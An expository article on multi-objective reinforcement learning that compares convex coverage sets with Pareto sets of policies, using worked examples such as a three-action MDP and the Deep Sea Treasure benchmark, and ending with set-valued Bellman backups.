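# Convex coverage sets and Pareto sets of policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning

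## Policies judged on several objectives and the two sets of candidates

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback called reward. Usually the reward at each step is one number, and the program looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dam operator who has to store water for the irrigation season, while people on the shore worry about floods. A policy that holds back more water in spring does better on irrigation and worse on floods. Which policy is better overall depends on how much each objective counts, and often nobody has decided that.

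An algorithm can return a set of candidate policies instead of a single one. The two main proposals for this set are the convex coverage set and the Pareto set. The convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. The Pareto set, which is usually larger, contains every policy that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

### Policies and value vectors

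The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so an infinite sequence of rewards still has a finite total.

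A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case, the rule may depend on the whole history of states and actions (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy only on the current state. A deterministic policy prescribes one action in each situation, while a randomised policy prescribes probabilities. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies. They are also the easiest to put into practice. Grand-Clément remarks that a doctor, for instance, may find it hard to explain why a random number generator picked the treatment.

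A mixture policy picks one of several fixed policies at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout. A stationary randomised policy instead picks an action at random at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

With a single reward, every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomising cannot help because the value of a randomised action is an average of the values of the deterministic actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. With several objectives, the values are vectors and may have no largest element, so this argument can fail and randomised policies can matter.

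A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP whose reward at each step is a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one number per objective. The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return on each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_0 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_k$ is the reward vector received $k$ steps after the start. The expectation also averages over starting states. This averaging is harmless in an ordinary MDP, because some policy is best from every starting state. In a MOMDP, changing the starting distribution can change which policies are candidates. Feinstein and colleagues also show that picking an attainable vector separately for each starting state may give a combination that no single Markovian policy achieves.

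### Why return a set at all

Combining the objectives into one number at the outset takes two steps, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Somebody has to supply a utility function, a rule $u$, linear or not, that turns a vector of values or returns into one number. Then somebody has to write down an ordinary MDP whose expected returns equal those numbers. The survey describes three scenarios in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. This is a response to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal, and so suggests that the designer should combine the objectives from the start.

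In the *unknown weights* scenario, the weights become known only after planning. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can estimate the cost of lost working time, and the operator has to buy pollution credits on an open market, so both objectives can be expressed in money. But the price of credits changes daily, and computing a new plan for a complex system each day may take too long. It is more efficient to compute, once, a set of policies that includes a best policy for any price, and then look up the right one when the price is known.

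In the *decision support* scenario, nobody can state the weights at any stage. For example, a new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may fall to a committee whose members want different things. Roijers and colleagues grant that one could put a price on the view, perhaps from the fall in nearby house prices, but argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is often much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues also object that fixing the weights in advance leaves the decision to an engineer, who must guess both the preferences of, say, a government and how the weights will affect behaviour. Doubling the reward for power output, for example, need not double the power.

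In the *known weights* scenario, the utility function is available from the start but is not linear. If it were a weighted sum, with a known weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, there would be nothing special to do, because the weights can go inside the sum:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_0) + \gamma\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1) + \gamma^2\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2) + \cdots\,\big]$$

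The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP with reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which standard methods can solve. This reduction doesn't work for a non-linear utility, because the better action can depend on the rewards already collected as well as on the current state. Suppose someone scores a run by the smaller of its two totals, and a state offers a choice between rewards of (4,4) and (0,5). If the run has already collected (3,3), then (4,4) gives (7,7) and a score of 7, while (0,5) gives (3,8) and a score of 3. If the run has collected (5,0), then (4,4) gives (9,4) and a score of 4, while (0,5) gives (5,5) and a score of 5. One can add the running totals to the state, but the number of states may then become unmanageable.

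With a non-linear utility $u$, one must also decide when to apply it. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), one averages the returns over runs and then applies $u$, while under expected scalarised returns (ESR), one applies $u$ to each run's outcome and then averages. The two criteria agree when $u$ is a weighted sum. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) matches SER to a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and speed, and ESR to a patient who will go through a treatment once.

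The known weights scenario ends with a single policy. It is a reason to use methods that keep the objectives separate, but only unknown weights and decision support are reasons to return several candidates.

### The definitions

Let $\Pi$ be the class of policies under consideration. A weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, gives each policy the score

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

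The policies that are best under at least one weighted sum form what this literature calls the convex hull:

$$CH(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } \mathbf{w},\ \ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the convex hull contains only policies that are optimal under some weighting of the objectives, so a policy that does badly on every objective is not in it. This differs from the meaning in geometry, where the convex hull of a set of points is the whole region filled by their weighted averages.

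A convex coverage set (CCS) is a subset of the convex hull that still contains a best policy for every weighted sum:

$$CCS(\Pi) \subseteq CH(\Pi), \quad \text{and for every } \mathbf{w} \text{ some } \pi \in CCS(\Pi) \text{ has } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi$$

The other family of definitions does without weights. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$, in symbols $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

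$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some } j$$

The Pareto set contains the policies that nothing in $\Pi$ dominates:

$$PS(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

The value vectors of these policies make up the Pareto front. (Roijers and colleagues, like many others, use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves.) A Pareto coverage set (PCS) is a subset of the Pareto set that keeps at least one policy for each value vector on the front:

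$$PCS(\Pi) \subseteq PS(\Pi), \quad \text{and for every } \pi' \in PS(\Pi) \text{ some } \pi \in PCS(\Pi) \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$$

The choice of coverage set depends on what is assumed about the user's utility function. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) give the usual choice as a convex coverage set (CCS) if the utility is a positive weighted sum of the objectives, and a Pareto coverage set (PCS) if it may be any increasing function. A user with an increasing utility always prefers more of one objective when there is no less of the others, so they never have reason to pick a policy that another one dominates. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also prove, in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, that in finite problems with a fixed number of steps, each policy outside the Pareto set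 is dominated by some policy in it.

Roijers and colleagues argue for a utility-based approach, which derives the right set of policies from what is known about the utility function and which policies the user will accept. They object to taking the Pareto set as the goal by default, which they call the axiomatic approach. The utility-based approach sometimes also leads to the Pareto set, but the choice is then justified by what is known about the utility function and the acceptable policies.

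### A worked example

Roijers and colleagues use an MOMDP with one state and three actions, adapted from an example White published in 1982. Action $a_1$ yields the reward (3,0), $a_2$ yields (0,3) and $a_3$ yields (1,1). The constant policies $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ always take $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, respectively.

A constant reward of 3 has the discounted total $3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying every value by $1-\gamma$ turns this total into 3, and it doesn't change how policies compare because it rescales them all by the same factor. Each constant policy's value vector is then the reward vector of its action.

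All three policies are Pareto-optimal among constant policies, because in each pair, each policy scores higher than the other on one objective. Policy $\pi_1$ scores higher than $\pi_3$ on the first objective, 3 to 1, and lower on the second, 0 to 1. Policy $\pi_2$ scores higher than $\pi_3$ on the second objective and lower on the first. Policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ also each score higher than the other on one objective.

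Weighted sums give a different verdict. Put weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second. Then the scores are:

| Policy | Scaled value vector | Score | $w=0.2$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\pi_1$ | (3,0) | $3w$ | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| $\pi_2$ | (0,3) | $3(1-w)$ | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| $\pi_3$ | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ always add up to 3, so the larger of them is never below 1.5. The score of $\pi_3$ is always 1, so $\pi_3$ scores at least 0.5 below the best policy under every weighting. The set $\{\pi_1, \pi_2\}$ is a convex coverage set, but a Pareto coverage set of the constant policies must contain all three.

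A Pareto-optimal policy is called supported if it is best under some weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. Here $\pi_3$ is unsupported because its value, (1,1), lies below the line joining (3,0) and (0,3). It is Pareto-optimal only among constant policies, since a policy that switches or randomises between $a_1$ and $a_2$ can do better than (1,1) on both objectives.

### Ties, and weights of zero

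A coverage set can leave out members of the full set it covers only when policies tie. For the Pareto set, only exact ties count. If a fourth action also yielded (3,0), the Pareto set would contain both policies with that value, and a PCS could drop either one. A CCS can drop more than duplicates. Suppose the fourth action yields (1.5,1.5) instead. Always taking it scores 1.5 under every weighting, which equals the best available score at $w = 0.5$ and is below the best at every other weighting. This policy is therefore in the convex hull, and it is supported. But $\{\pi_1, \pi_2\}$ is still a convex coverage set without it, because $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ also score 1.5 at $w = 0.5$. A PCS has to keep it, since no other constant policy has the same value vector. An algorithm that returns a small CCS may therefore leave out an even compromise that is optimal for some weighted sum.

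Hayes and colleagues note that with randomised policies the convex hull is typically infinite, but a finite convex coverage set (CCS) exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

Definitions differ on whether a weight may be zero. Roijers and colleagues require every weight to be positive, while *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization* (Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yıldırım, 2026) defines supported solutions with non-negative weights. Grand-Clément proves a guarantee for each case. If all the weights are positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If some weights are zero, a dominating policy might be better only on an objective with zero weight, and the sums would tie. The policy is then guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other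 policy is strictly better on every objective.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions, two of which yield (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). No other action reaches 0.8 on the first objective, so these two tie for best when all the weight is on that objective, even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2). Any positive weight on the second objective breaks the tie in favor of (0.8, 0.7).

Replacing a policy in a coverage set with one that dominates it loses nothing, because the dominating policy scores at least as well under every non-negative weighting. Allowing zero weights also does not make $\pi_3$ optimal in the three-action example, since the bound of 1.5 holds for every $w$ from 0 to 1.

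The dispute is over policies like $\pi_3$. Defenders of the convex coverage set say that an algorithm may discard such a policy, because no weighting of the objectives makes it optimal and some combination of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ will serve anyone who wants a compromise. Defenders of the Pareto set reply that a user may have good reason to prefer a steady (1,1) to any such combination, and that discarding the policy beforehand takes that choice away from the user.

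## Why weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies, and the case for the Pareto set

In the three-action example, no weighting makes $\pi_3$ the best policy, although no other constant policy dominates it. In larger problems, weighted sums can miss most Pareto-optimal policies in this way, for a geometric reason. The case for the Pareto set depends on these missed policies, but its defenders must also show that someone could want one of them and have no equally good alternative.

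### The last line to touch

Suppose there are two objectives. Plot each policy's value vector as a point, with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Put weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second. All points with the same score $c$ lie on the line

$$wV_1 + (1-w)V_2 = c$$

Raising $c$ moves this line up and to the right without changing its slope. The last attainable points it touches have the highest score, so their policies are best under $w$. A different weighting changes the slope and may make the line touch a different point last. With three objectives, the lines become planes.

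However one tilts the line, it passes (1,1) while (3,0) or (0,3) is still ahead of it.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be a policy's value vector, and suppose that some point on the segment between two attainable vectors $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ is higher than $\mathbf{P}$ on every objective. That point is $\lambda\mathbf{A} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{B}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The weights are non-negative and at least one of them is positive, so

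$$\lambda\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{A}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{B}) > \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{P}$$

The left-hand side is an average of the scores of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so $\mathbf{A}$ or $\mathbf{B}$ scores higher than $\mathbf{P}$. This holds for every $\mathbf{w}$, so the policy is unsupported. For (1,1), taking $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the higher point (1.5,1.5).

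With more objectives, the average may need to include more than two vectors, but the proof is the same. Conversely, if no average of attainable vectors is higher than $\mathbf{P}$ on every objective, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a weighting under which $\mathbf{P}$ is best.

A Pareto front is convex if it bulges outward everywhere, and concave where it bends inward. Weighted sums can reach every part of a convex front, but they miss policies where the front is concave.

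Dents can arise in practical problems when some choices are all-or-nothing. In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) schedule drones that carry computing equipment for users on the ground, trading energy against delay. At most one drone can serve each user at a time, and a drone's power use falls and then rises with its speed (hovering takes 25% more power than flying at 8.4 metres per second). They argue, with a short proof like the one above, that these features make the set of attainable values non-convex. Non-convexity makes unsupported Pareto-optimal schedules possible, but it doesn't establish how many there are, since a set can be non-convex far from its Pareto front.

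Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal points even when the cloud of points looks convex, because some points near its edge lie slightly behind the segment joining their neighbours. *Pareto-depth for Multiple-query Image Retrieval* (2014) cites a theorem that weighted sums miss at least a sixth of the Pareto-optimal points in such a cloud when the points are random and scored on two criteria. The theorem does not measure how much a user loses by missing these points, and in a dense cloud their neighbours may be almost as good. Policies are also not random points, so the fraction may be quite different in a MOMDP.

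### Evenly spaced weights

An algorithm that tries only some weightings can also miss supported policies. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, already described the problem with non-convex fronts as well known and gave a geometrical argument for it. They also investigated why evenly spaced weights often yield unevenly spaced solutions even when the front is convex. They explain that a weighting fixes the slope of the line, and so selects the point where the front has that slope. A small change of weight therefore moves the solution a long way where the front is nearly straight, but hardly at all where it bends sharply.

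For example, suppose the front is the curve $V_2 = 1 - V_1^2$, with $V_1$ running from 0 to 1. The slope of the curve is $-2V_1$ and the slope of the line is $-w/(1-w)$, so the line touches the curve last at

$$V_1 = \frac{w}{2(1-w)}$$

until $w$ reaches 2/3. From there on, the line touches the end of the curve, at $V_1 = 1$. Eleven evenly spaced weights give these solutions:

| Weight $w$ | Solution $V_1$ |
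| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 |

Five of the eleven weights give solutions in the first third of the range, four give the same endpoint, and only two give solutions in between. Shah and Jeewa (2025) had a similar practical problem in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, where they compared learning algorithms using weights 0.1 apart. They concluded that finding weights that sample the whole front is complex.

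A finer grid, or a better choice of weights, can recover any supported value that the grid skipped. No grid recovers $\pi_3$.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The usual reference for this limitation in reinforcement learning is Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that learning systems should produce a set of solutions approximating the Pareto front, and that scalarisation, then the common technique, is fundamentally limited in finding Pareto-optimal policies. They supplied three test problems with known Pareto fronts, so that others could check what an algorithm had missed. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* still cites them but states the limitation more narrowly, saying that linear scalarisation cannot find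 deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front.

The best-known test problem of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, trace it to a benchmark suite that Vamplew and others published in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with ten treasures on the sea bed. Treasures further from the start are worth more. The submarine moves one square at a time, each step takes one unit of time, and the run ends when it reaches a treasure. The problem is deterministic. Cassimon and colleagues prove that a policy that bumps into an obstacle, or runs out of time without finding a treasure, is Pareto-dominated. The remaining candidates for the Pareto set are the shortest routes to each treasure.

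In the original version, all ten of these routes are Pareto-optimal, because each longer route leads to a more valuable treasure. We can see which routes a weighting can select by drawing a line from the nearest treasure, worth 1 after 1 step, to the furthest, worth 124 after 19 steps. The line rises by $123/18$, or about 6.83, per step. The third column of the table shows how much each treasure would have to be worth to lie on it.

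| Treasure | Steps | Value on the line | Best under some weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 | no |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 | no |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 | no |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | no |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 | no |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 | no |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 | no |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 | no |
| 124 | 19 | 124 | yes |

The eight treasures in the middle all fall well short of the line, so weighted sums can select only the two extremes. If $w$ is the weight on treasure, the two extremes tie when $123w = 18(1-w)$, which gives $w \approx 0.13$. Below that weight, the best policy moves down one square and stops, while above it the best policy goes to the treasure worth 124. A user who wants a decent treasure in about ten steps cannot express that preference with weights.

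Experiments match this calculation. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained a learner on the original version with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It found two of the ten policies with weighted sums and eight with the Tchebycheff function, a non-linear function defined below. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), one of the two baselines also found only the two extremes, while the paper's proposed method found all ten points.

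Van Moffaert and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.9. The same two policies are still the only supported ones, but the tie between them moves to $w \approx 0.30$. Of the eleven weightings, those with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should therefore select the nearest treasure, and the other seven should select the furthest. The weightings did split into groups of four and seven. Discounting also removes one policy from the Pareto set. The treasure worth 24 comes four steps after the one worth 16, and $24 \times 0.9^4$ is about 15.7, so the earlier treasure is better on both objectives.

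Not all results on "Deep Sea Treasure" use this version. Cassimon and colleagues note that the treasure values vary between publications, and that one group changed them to make the problem convex. The default version in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems, is also convex. According to the library's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, the default map uses values that Yang and others published in 2019, with a top treasure of 23.7 instead of 124. The library's list of *Available environments* gives the original values under a separate name that includes the word "concave". *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) uses Yang's values, and its runs with fixed weightings found policies for eight of the ten points. An algorithm based on weighted sums can therefore do well on the convex version and find only two policies on the original.

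### What the Pareto set assumes about the user

Missing an unsupported policy matters only if some users' preferences are not a weighted sum of the objectives, because such a policy never maximizes a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can extract two minerals. If it sells both on the open market, the weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the revenue. But suppose the company has clients who want different minerals, and three sites to choose from. One site holds only the first mineral, another holds only the second, and the third holds smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it keeps all of the clients at least partly satisfied. This preference is reasonable, but if the third site is unsupported, no weighted sum of the two quantities can express it.

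The Pareto set allows for such preferences because it requires only that utility increase with each objective. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a utility function that violates this assumption without a highly unnatural notion of reward. They also point out that some such assumption is necessary, because if a user might prefer less of an objective and nothing else is known about their utility, an algorithm cannot discard any policy.

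Could one assume no more than this and still make do with a smaller set? The Tchebycheff function (also spelled Chebyshev) shows that one cannot. It scores a policy by how far it falls short of a reference point $\mathbf{p}$, which is better than anything attainable on each objective:

$$\psi(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|p_i - V_i^{\pi}| \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i^{\pi}|$$

The first term is the largest weighted shortfall. The second term, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, ensures that improving any objective raises the score.

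In the three-action example, take $\mathbf{p} = (4,4)$, equal weights and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Policy $\pi_3$ falls short by 3 on both objectives and scores $-1.5 - 0.03 = -1.53$. Policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ each fall short by 1 on one objective and by 4 on the other, and score $-2 - 0.025 = -2.025$. A user with this utility function therefore prefers (1,1) to (3,0) or (0,3).

Roijers and colleagues report that Perny and Weng proved in 2010 that, for every Pareto-optimal policy, some weights make it best under the Tchebycheff function. When there are finitely many value vectors, one can find the weights directly. If $\mathbf{V}^*$ is the value vector of the desired policy, setting each $w_i$ proportional to $1/(p_i - V_i^*)$ makes all of that policy's weighted shortfalls equal. No other policy dominates it, so any policy with a different value vector is worse on at least one objective and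 has a larger weighted shortfall there. The desired policy therefore has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall, and it remains best when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

In Deep Sea Treasure, with a reference point of 125 for treasure and 0 for time, minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from that point selects the treasure worth 50 when the weights are about 0.16 on treasure and 0.84 on time. On a plot, points with the same largest weighted shortfall form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach points where the Pareto front curves inward.

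So anyone who knows only that the user's utility is increasing has to keep at least one policy for every value vector on the Pareto front. This protects against the worst case, but it doesn't show that many people have utilities like the Tchebycheff function. Stronger evidence for that would have to come from what users choose.

Fairness is one area where researchers already use non-linear functions. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* mentions two that researchers apply to systems with several users. One of them, Nash social welfare, multiplies the users' values. If the two objectives in the three-action example are the values for two people, $\pi_3$ scores $1 \times 1 = 1$ and the other two policies each score $3 \times 0 = 0$.

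### Why a policy may have to be deterministic

A user with a non-linear utility may still not need $\pi_3$. Picking $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ at random gives (1.5,1.5) on average, and Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that the Pareto front is always convex if randomised policies are allowed. Anyone arguing for the Pareto set therefore needs a reason to rule out randomised policies.

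Röpke and colleagues write that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. They observe that in safety-critical settings, randomised policies may have catastrophic outcomes even though they Pareto-dominate deterministic ones. This is possible because Pareto dominance compares expected values, which can be high even if a few outcomes are disastrous. On accountability, Roijers and colleagues and Grand-Clément both point to medical treatment, where flipping a coin to choose the course of action may be inappropriate. Interpretability matters to anyone who has to check a policy beforehand or predict what it will do, and a deterministic policy gives them only one action to examine in each situation.

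These are good reasons in medicine or aviation, but not everywhere. Roijers and colleagues themselves think that most applications give no reason to exclude randomised policies from the outset. The case for the Pareto set is therefore strongest when the user's utility may be non-linear and the policy has to be deterministic.

### Policies that take turns

Deterministic policies can also vary over time, and this complicates the case. In the three-action example, consider the policy that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$, starting with $a_1$. It receives 3 on the first objective at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With the same scaling by $1-\gamma$ as before, its value on that objective is

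$$(1-\gamma)\,(3 + 3\gamma^2 + 3\gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{3(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{3}{1+\gamma}$$

The rewards on the second objective arrive one step later, so its value there is $\gamma$ times as large. The value vector is

$$\left(\frac{3}{1+\gamma},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)$$

The first component is always above 1.5, and the second is at least 1 when $3\gamma \ge 1+\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma \ge 0.5$. The vector therefore dominates (1,1) for any such $\gamma$. It is (2,1) at $\gamma = 0.5$ and about (1.58,1.42) at $\gamma = 0.9$.

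White showed in 1982 that a deterministic non-stationary policy can Pareto-dominate a deterministic stationary policy, even one that no other deterministic stationary policy dominates. An algorithm that searches only the stationary policies would return $\pi_3$ as Pareto-optimal and miss the policies that dominate it. A Pareto set of deterministic policies must therefore include non-stationary ones, which makes it harder to compute. Roijers and colleagues explain that a single table of values for states and actions can no longer describe each policy, because the best action may also depend on the time step.

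Like alternation, taking $a_1$ once and $a_2$ ever after can dominate $\pi_3$. Its value is $(3(1-\gamma),\ 3\gamma)$, which is (1.8, 1.2) at $\gamma = 0.4$ and dominates (1, 1) from $\gamma = 1/3$ up to $\gamma = 2/3$. Below 1/3, no deterministic policy dominates $\pi_3$. Any other deterministic policy must depart from $a_3$ at some step, and from then on its value on one of the objectives is at most $3\gamma$, which is less than 1. So when $\gamma < 1/3$, $\pi_3$ is Pareto-optimal among all deterministic policies but still unsupported.

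When $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, by contrast, deterministic policies can reach every point on the segment from (3,0) to (0,3) by dividing the steps between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The discounted weight of each step is no greater than that of all later steps together, so a policy can split the total weight between the two actions in any proportion. The Pareto set is therefore infinite, even though the problem has only one state and three actions. Since every policy in the set is supported, White's example shows a difficulty in computing the Pareto set, but at these discount factors it gives no reason to prefer that set to the convex coverage set.

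In Deep Sea Treasure, by contrast, the run ends at the first treasure, so the submarine cannot alternate between the near treasure and the far one. The eight middle policies therefore stay unsupported even if policies can depend on time. Unsupported policies are likely to matter most in tasks like this, where an early choice rules out the alternatives for the rest of the run.

### Deriving the set from what users want

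Many researchers adopt the Pareto set without checking whether the conditions for it hold. Under the utility-based approach, which Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues also defend in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, the Pareto set is right when someone has established that the utility may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. Otherwise, it may be larger than necessary. Some researchers who develop algorithms for the Pareto front also qualify its use. In his doctoral thesis, Röpke (2026) describes the front as capturing efficient trade-offs "for certain decision-makers".

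Knowing a little more about the user can shrink the Pareto set without assuming a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues describe a fairness assumption that Perny and others introduced in 2013: if the total over all objectives stays the same, a smaller difference between two objectives is better. In the earlier example of constant policies, adding the fourth action that yields (1.5,1.5) gives a Pareto set of (3,0), (0,3) and (1.5,1.5). All three total 3, so only (1.5,1.5) remains under the fairness assumption. A convex coverage set may leave out this tied policy, so a user who cares about fairness in this sense could find that set too small, even though the Pareto set is larger than they need.

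## Algorithms that compute the Pareto set

An algorithm that maximises weighted sums never selects an unsupported policy, so computing the whole Pareto set requires other methods. The oldest method keeps sets of value vectors throughout the calculation. Later algorithms train a neural network to produce a return the user requests, or solve a series of constrained problems with one objective each. Some recent methods are described as computing a Pareto front but in effect return a convex coverage set.

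### Backing up sets of vectors

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation gives the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. White's 1982 algorithm replaces these numbers with sets of vectors:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \Big\{\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf{v}_{s'} \;:\; \mathbf{v}_{s'} \in \mathcal{V}(s')\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{V}(s) = ND\Big(\bigcup_{a}\mathcal{Q}(s,a)\Big)$$

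Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $ND$ removes every vector that another vector in the set dominates. Each member of $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ comes from picking one vector for each possible next state.

For example, suppose action $a$ yields (1,0) and leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The set for $x$ is {(4,0), (0,4)} and the set for $y$ is {(6,0), (2,2)}. A policy can decide separately what to do in $x$ and in $y$, so there are four combinations:

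| Choice in $x$ | Choice in $y$ | Average | Value of $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4,0) | (6,0) | (5,0) | (3.5,0) |
| (4,0) | (2,2) | (3,1) | (2.5,0.5) |
| (0,4) | (6,0) | (3,2) | (2.5,1) |
| (0,4) | (2,2) | (1,3) | (1.5,1.5) |

The third combination dominates the second, so three vectors remain. If another action $b$ has the set {(2,1), (0,3)}, then (2.5,1) also eliminates (2,1). The set for the starting state is therefore (3.5,0), (2.5,1), (1.5,1.5) and (0,3). The vector (1.5,1.5) is unsupported because some weighted averages of (2.5,1) and (0,3), such as (1.55,1.76), are higher on both objectives, but the set-valued backup still keeps it.

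An algorithm can prune dominated vectors at every state without losing any Pareto-optimal vectors. A backup only multiplies vectors by non-negative numbers and adds them, so replacing a vector with one that dominates it never makes a combination worse.

### Why the sets explode, and how to approximate them

If an action has $k$ possible next states with $n$ vectors each, there are $n^k$ combinations to check. The sets can also grow in deterministic problems. In the three-action example from earlier, the values of the two objectives add up to the same total for every sequence of $h$ choices between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so no sequence dominates another. At $\gamma = 0.9$, no two sequences have the same value vector. The set therefore contains at least $2^h$ vectors after $h$ backups, which is 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty.

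Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, explain that the number of non-stationary policies grows exponentially. They note that Wiering and de Jong (2007) avoided this growth with an operator that enforces consistent choices, but only for deterministic transitions. Enforcing consistency can exclude better policies, since non-stationary policies can dominate the best stationary ones.

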